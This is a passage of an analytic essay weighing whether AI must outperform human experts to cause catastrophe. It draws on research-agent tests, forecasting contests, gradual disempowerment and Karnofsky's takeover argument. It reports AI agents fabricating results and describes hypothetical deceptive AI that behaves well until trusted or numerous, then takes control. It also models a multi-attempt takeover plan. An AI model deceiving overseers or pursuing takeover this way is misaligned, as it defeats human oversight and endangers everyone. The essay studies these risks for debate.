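Their main evidence is a test described in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article whose title says AI can't do your research for you yet. Kapoor's team chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an AI system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the same research questions. It had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' original authors scored the results two and one out of six.

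The system handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and detected some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when its method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing power unused, which suggests that it failed to detect how much was still wrong.

Other tests had similar results. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents write 15 papers each, following up on work by scientists at American national laboratories. The scientists set conditions based on their own unpublished research. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to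 discover a training method as good as one human researchers had recently found. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

The objection that humans also fail has some merit here too. The researchers compared AI with people who had already succeeded, and didn't give other scientists the same questions, time and budget. Many competent scientists would also fail to rediscover a particular method in a week. But that doesn't excuse the invented results in Welleck's test, which would end a human scientist's career.

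These results also suggest that poor feedback isn't the whole problem. Owen and Bye's agents could measure whether a training method worked, which gave them a fairly clear goal, but they still had to decide which ideas were worth trying. An open-ended task can therefore have a verifiable result, and AI may struggle to choose a direction even when it can check the result.

The three tests show a gap, but they don't yet show that it is growing. Showing growth would require several rounds of the same open-ended test, and Kapoor and colleagues describe their results as the first from a test they plan to repeat. None of the tests involved an opponent, so they are more direct evidence of a shortfall in independent research than of one in politics or negotiation.

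### How do critics answer the ceiling claim?

AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think the limit lies at the human level. People's abilities differ enormously, and the best person in a village is rarely the best in the world. Better methods also keep raising the record. The group suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have placed the limit of forecasting at professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without software in 2020. It thinks the latest record is very unlikely to be the limit.

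This history is a good reason to distrust claims that the current best performance is the limit, but it doesn't show how much room is left. A child learning noughts and crosses also improves for a while, then plays perfectly and can't improve further. AI Futures Project grants that forecasting may have little room for improvement and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

The group also compares the ceiling claim to seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. But a car is faster than a runner because it doesn't depend on human legs, while an AI forecaster still depends on the available information, as people do. An AI can escape that limit only partly, by finding information that people could have found but didn't, as Preseen's system did when it read election results in Amharic.

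*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another response to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of protein folding. Human methods of predicting a protein's structure stopped improving at around 40% accuracy, and then the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. People had mistaken the limit of their own methods for a limit on prediction itself, which shows that a long plateau in human performance is weak evidence of a ceiling. However, a protein's structure already exists and researchers can check it in a laboratory, while an election may depend on a scandal that hasn't happened yet.

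The same essay says that events are already falsifying Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions. When it was published, AI forecast better than the typical member of the public but was still about 20% behind superforecasters. Neither that result nor AI's parity with superforecasters since then falsifies the prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people. On persuasion, the essay cites the debates that GPT-4 won and several deaths by suicide after conversations with AI. The deaths are a serious concern, but they don't show whether AI is more persuasive than a trained human manipulator.

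The essay has a stronger reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that it isn't meaningful to call AI more intelligent than people who use it as a tool. It argues that this is almost true by definition, because any improvement in the AI also improves the team. In chess, Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a person with a computer beat the strongest computer alone, but according to the essay, the person had stopped adding anything by about 2013. If a team ties with an AI because it copies the AI's moves, the tie isn't evidence that humans are near a ceiling.

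### Could forecasting settle the question?

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's response, proposed a test on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, that level may be special, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI goes far beyond that level, we should expect it to do the same in other skills. Alexander expected a good idea of the result within a year and a decisive answer within two. If AI kept improving at its July 2026 rate, it would be well ahead of the best human forecasters by summer 2027.

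It is a good test because the two sides expect different results and neither can easily change the scores. It has already surprised people. Alexander reported that Metaculus users put the chance that a bot would win the summer 2026 Cup at only 15%, and a bot won. This doesn't show that the forecast was bad, since events with a 15% chance do sometimes happen.

A clear and repeated AI lead would refute the prediction about forecasting, but a plateau would be harder to interpret. AI could appear to hit a ceiling because developers had run out of good training methods, or because the professionals were using AI and so kept up as it improved. Metaculus could reduce the second problem by adding a team of professionals who agree not to use AI. If bots from several developers then stopped at about the same score as that team, while the underlying models kept improving at other tasks, the ceiling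 claim would have much better support.

Even a decisive result might not apply to other skills. A limit on predicting elections wouldn't imply a limit on winning them, because a campaign can change how people vote.

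## Must AI beat human opponents to cause a catastrophe, or only match fallible experts?

Whether an AI would have to beat capable human opponents depends on how the catastrophe happens. If people misuse AI or hand their decisions over to it, matching experts could be enough, and even an AI somewhat worse than experts might do great harm. An AI that tried to seize control against organised resistance would need more than an expert's average skill, because the people resisting would adapt and have AI of their own.

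| Route to catastrophe | What the AI must do | Is parity enough? |
|---|---|---|
| People misuse expert help | Technical work that its user can't do | Yes, and less may do |
| Institutions hand over decisions | Most kinds of work, more cheaply than people | Yes, and less may do if it is cheap |
| A small group seizes power | Carry out orders that people might refuse | Often, if rivals lack similar AI |
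| Leaders follow overconfident advice in a crisis | Gain the leaders' trust | Yes, but human advisers may be just as dangerous |
| AI seeks control against resistance | Defeat people who adapt and have AI | Only with other advantages, such as numbers |

### People who misuse expert help

An AI that only matches existing experts can still give more people the ability to do harm, though it can't give an attacker a method that no expert could devise. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out some kind of attack, but only 10 have the technical skill. If AI supplied the missing skill to one in ten of the others, the number of capable attackers would rise from 10 to 109, and none of the new attackers would need to be more skilled than the original 10.

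The shortfall claim gives little reassurance about this route, because the attacker supplies the aim and the strategy while the AI helps with technical problems, many of which have checkable answers.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why training a model to refuse harmful requests can't be the main defence. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email will be used for advertising or fraud. They would rather strengthen the defences that an attacker meets later, such as email filters and, for biological weapons, checks on people who try to buy the materials. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own software first.

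More attackers would still make the defenders' job harder. If defences stopped 99% of capable attackers, ten attackers would achieve 0.1 successes on average, and 109 would achieve about 1.1. To bring the average back to 0.1, the defenders would have to stop 99.9%. This matters most for harm that nobody can reverse, such as deaths in an epidemic, and less for harm like a stolen payment, which a bank can refund.

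### Institutions that hand over decisions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI plots to take it and AI's abilities improve only gradually. They start from the premise that economies and governments serve people because they depend on people. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

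If AI could do this work more cheaply, firms that kept human staff would lose business to competitors that used it. Workers would lose their income and much of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to an oil-funded one, which depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them. In the milder version of their scenario, people stay prosperous but have little influence. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

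An AI could displace people in this way even if its decisions were slightly worse. Suppose each decision by a human manager earns a firm £1,000 and costs £200 in salary, while each decision by an AI earns £900 and costs £5. The firm keeps £895 per decision with the AI and £800 with the manager, so it has a reason to replace the manager.

The poor feedback that might keep AI below human experts also makes such replacements easier, because an institution may not notice that its AI has worse judgment than the staff who left. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls that a false rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank, because customers who believe it withdraw their money. Similarly, institutions that wrongly believed AI had matched expert strategists might come to depend on it.

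This route does require AI to be useful in a wide range of jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns a world where machines compete with people in almost every role. If AI remained poor at politics and strategy, people would keep the jobs that need those skills, but few people have such jobs. Having a human finance minister would do little for an accountant who had lost her livelihood. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies risks by features such as intent and competence, likewise lists the competence behind gradual loss of control as "variable".

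Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their scenario has plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process. Jedlička expects people to react before AI has replaced them, and thinks movements for and against AI could divert or reverse the trend.

Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. Remedies may also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, those people depend on its goodwill just as it stops needing their taxes.

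Neither side measures how strong these forces are. But the objection shows that this route has human opponents too, including unions, voters and regulators. The companies and governments that benefited would argue on the AI's behalf, so it wouldn't have to outwit these opponents itself. Much would depend on timing, because a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers.

### A small group that seizes power

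Someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs many people to obey. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, and those people can refuse orders or let the government fall. If AI did their jobs, a ruler would have fewer people to win over.

Suppose a seizure of power needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has an 80% chance of going along with it, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 1%. If obedient machines replaced 15 of them, the chance would rise to about 33%. Real commanders watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions aren't independent. But the example shows how AI could make a coup easier without fighting any better than the commanders it replaced.

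The plotters would supply the political judgment, so they might succeed even if AI's own strategic ability fell short. They would still face opponents who adapt, such as loyal officers and foreign governments. If those opponents had equally good AI, systems that only matched human soldiers might give the plotters no military advantage. The danger is greater if one group controls the best systems, or if a government automates its forces before anyone resists.

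One possible safeguard is AI that refuses too. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Such refusals could replace part of the check that automation removes, if training reliably produces the intended behaviour. But a group that could retrain the model, or build its own, could leave out the refusal.

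### Overconfident advice in a crisis

An AI adviser could contribute to a war just by being as overconfident as Friedman's officials, who were right only 57% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. If a leader struck first whenever such an adviser was 90% sure that an attack was coming, 43 of every 100 strikes would be mistakes.

However, if an AI made this error exactly as often as human advisers, the risk from any single piece of advice would stay the same. A better-calibrated AI would reduce that risk, and such an AI is plausible now that AI roughly matches the best professional forecasters on ordinary questions. An AI that only matches human experts could therefore contribute to a catastrophe without making one more likely.

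AI could still increase the risk by changing how mistakes combine. Suppose two advisers each mistake a false alarm for an attack 10% of the time, and the leader acts only if both report an attack. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same alarm 1% of the time. If both rely on one model and repeat its mistakes, that figure rises to 10%, although each adviser is as accurate as before. Faster advice might also leave less time to discover that the alarm was false.

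Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where errors are dangerous, but that expectation doesn't cover military AI. They exclude it from their essay, saying it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis.

### Could human-level AI win through numbers?

The other routes all rely on people using AI or trusting it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and joined Anthropic in 2025, argued in 2022 that AI could also win an open conflict without being cleverer than people. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems with human-like skills would coordinate to overthrow humanity, and left aside why they might want to.

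Karnofsky reasons that an AI would take far more computing power to train than to run. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first AI able to do any remote job could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each, so there might soon be billions. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack humanity using only the internet.

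People could at first switch off the computers that hostile AI systems run on. Karnofsky therefore expects these systems to behave well until they are numerous, and then to secure their own computers with the help of human allies. He compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless isolated attacks until they see a chance to act together.

The estimate of several hundred million copies assumes that training takes a huge amount of computing. By Erdil's figures, if a network learned as efficiently as a brain, the computing used to train it (10^24 operations) would be enough to run only about 32 copies for a year. But training with less computing wouldn't necessarily mean fewer copies, because companies would still own their data centres. The maximum number of copies would depend on how much hardware the AI could use and how much each copy needed.

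Running many copies of an AI also helps with some tasks more than others. A million copies can each examine a different program for flaws, but if they all misjudge an opponent in the same way, consulting a million is hardly better than consulting one. Karnofsky's argument therefore works best for research, engineering and making money, where even Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very useful. It works less well for recruiting allies and deceiving investigators, which depend more on the skills in dispute.

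An AI might try to avoid relying on those skills by first improving its technical abilities. In the 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky treats persuasion as an overrated risk and AI-driven research as the main worry. If human-level systems greatly sped up AI research, they might not stay at the human level for long. The danger would then come from later systems that were better than humans at many tasks, and the argument would no longer show that matching humans was enough to cause a catastrophe.

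### The opponents would have AI too

Human defenders would also have AI. Barak and Edelman argue that an AI with long-term goals would face people using "short-term" AI, which completes tasks such as writing software but doesn't pursue plans of its own for years. They think a takeover could happen only if AI with long-term goals were far more useful in several important fields than AI without them.

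They doubt that it would be. Engineers may be able to extract useful parts from a long-term system and use them for short-term tasks. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding it, so people could benefit from an AI's work without trusting its judgment. For example, AI could help defenders write software with a proof that the software lacks certain security flaws, and a simple program could check the proof.

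Matching an unaided expert is therefore not enough for an AI that has to overcome resistance. If AI helps the defenders as much as the attacker, the attacker needs some other advantage.

But the defenders' AI might not stay on their side. The most worrying case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is one in which AI systems across the world coordinate, including most of those people rely on for help. Barak and Edelman think that short-term systems can't, by design, have the goal of taking over the world. They concede in a footnote that training might accidentally produce long-term goals, though they expect this to be easier to avoid than misaligned goals in a system meant to plan for the long term.

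In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says coordination is a likely obstacle for AI systems, since those at different companies might struggle to work together. He also suggests that several responsible companies could use their own systems to detect and counter hostile ones, and notes that the side with 90% of the resources has usually won in the past. But he thinks people would be in great trouble if almost all AI systems wanted to take over, even for different reasons. His disagreement with Barak and Edelman is therefore partly about how many systems would turn against their users, and a contest between one AI and one expert can't settle that question.

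### Does ability bring power?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI may be able to plan a bank's investments, but it has little power over them unless someone lets it trade. They think society can prevent very capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe, largely because organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. For example, if a robot sent to buy paper clips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory.

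This protects people from an AI that reveals its faults early, but a deceptive AI might hide them. Karnofsky suggests in the 80,000 Hours interview that a hostile AI's best strategy could be to stay helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more. By the time it acted, they might be unable to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. They say that developers can examine a system's internal workings and that progress in AI also improves the tools for detecting deception.

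AI Futures Project doubts that organisations will be so careful, because the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites the social media chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its developer briefly took it down, and millions of people kept using it after it returned. The group agrees that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is near the human level, but thinks that using them against a far more capable system would be like using ordinary computer security against a determined national intelligence agency.

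An AI that waited would gain power by the same process as in gradual disempowerment, and would need to defeat people only at the end, if at all. But waiting is also risky for the AI, because companies replace their models often and a newer model might not share the old one's goals. The AI would also have to behave well in every test, because its developers would need to catch it only once.

### Twenty attempts at a five-step plan

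A reader who commented on Barak and Edelman's essay points out that an AI needs to find only one kind of plan that gives it a large advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every kind. The AI may also be able to try more than once, in which case even a mediocre strategist could be dangerous.

Suppose a plan has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, and every step must work. The whole plan then succeeds 0.6^5 of the time, or about 8%. Twenty independent attempts have about an 80% chance of producing at least one success:

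1 − (1 − 0.078)^20 ≈ 0.80

An attacker with only one attempt would need a 96% chance of success at each step to do as well. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for much lower skill.

But the attempts may not be independent, because copies of a model share many weaknesses and may all face the same defences. For example, a step that depends on whether the defenders have a certain safeguard may work in every attempt or in none. The table shows how much this matters.

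| Steps that succeed or fail together in all 20 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One | 56% |
| Two | 36% |
| Three | 22% |
| Four | 13% |
| All five | 8% |

If all five steps have shared results, the later attempts fail for the same reasons as the first, and repetition adds nothing.

The defenders may also learn from a failed attempt. Suppose the first failure alerts them, and their response lowers each step's chance of success from 60% to 40%. Every later attempt then has about a 1% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls to about 24%. If the defenders keep learning, so that each failure cuts every step's chance by a tenth of its current value, the attacker has only about an 18% chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts. If they shut the attacker down after the first failure, the chance is 8%.

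The attacker may also learn. If it used the first failure to raise its chance of success at each step to 70%, and the defenders did nothing, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts would be 97%.

In all these cases, the attacker starts with the same 60% chance at each step. Its overall chance of success ranges from 8% to 97%, depending on whether the attempts share weaknesses and which side learns from failure. Raising its skill from 60% to 70% a step would increase its overall chance from 8% to 17% if it had only one attempt. Adaptation therefore matters more to this dispute than average skill. An AI might match experts on average but repeat a mistake that its opponents have noticed, or it might start below the experts and improve faster than its opponents can respond. Few tests of current models against experienced people measure whether a model does either.

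The attacker could avoid alerting the defenders by making all 20 attempts at once. But then it couldn't learn from the failures, and the attempts might still share weaknesses. Defenders may also miss an attempt or mistake it for an ordinary software fault. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but doubts that scattered incidents would make the world stop using AI.

### What do past catastrophes show?

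Fallible leaders have caused many catastrophes. States that started large wars after 1945 won only about a third of them, but people died whether the attacker won or lost. A leader can therefore do enormous harm without being good at strategy, and so could an AI that controlled an army. Barak and Edelman note that Joseph Stalin, Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin have all controlled nuclear weapons, although they use this to argue that people are dangerous even without AI.

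This history shows what people with poor judgment can do once they have power, but it is weaker evidence about how an AI would get power. Some dictators defeated organised opponents on their way to office, so human-level ability is sometimes enough to take over a country. But they had human followers, and many others with similar abilities tried and failed. Counting only the successes would make seizing power look much easier than it is.

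Past catastrophes also stopped short of permanently disempowering humanity. Cold Takes notes that civilisation survived the world wars and didn't seem to come very close to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues think such harm was limited partly because even abhorrent regimes depended on people. This dependence left people some influence and eventually brought down regimes that failed to meet basic needs. If AI ended it, a ruler no more capable than past dictators might do more lasting damage than any of them.
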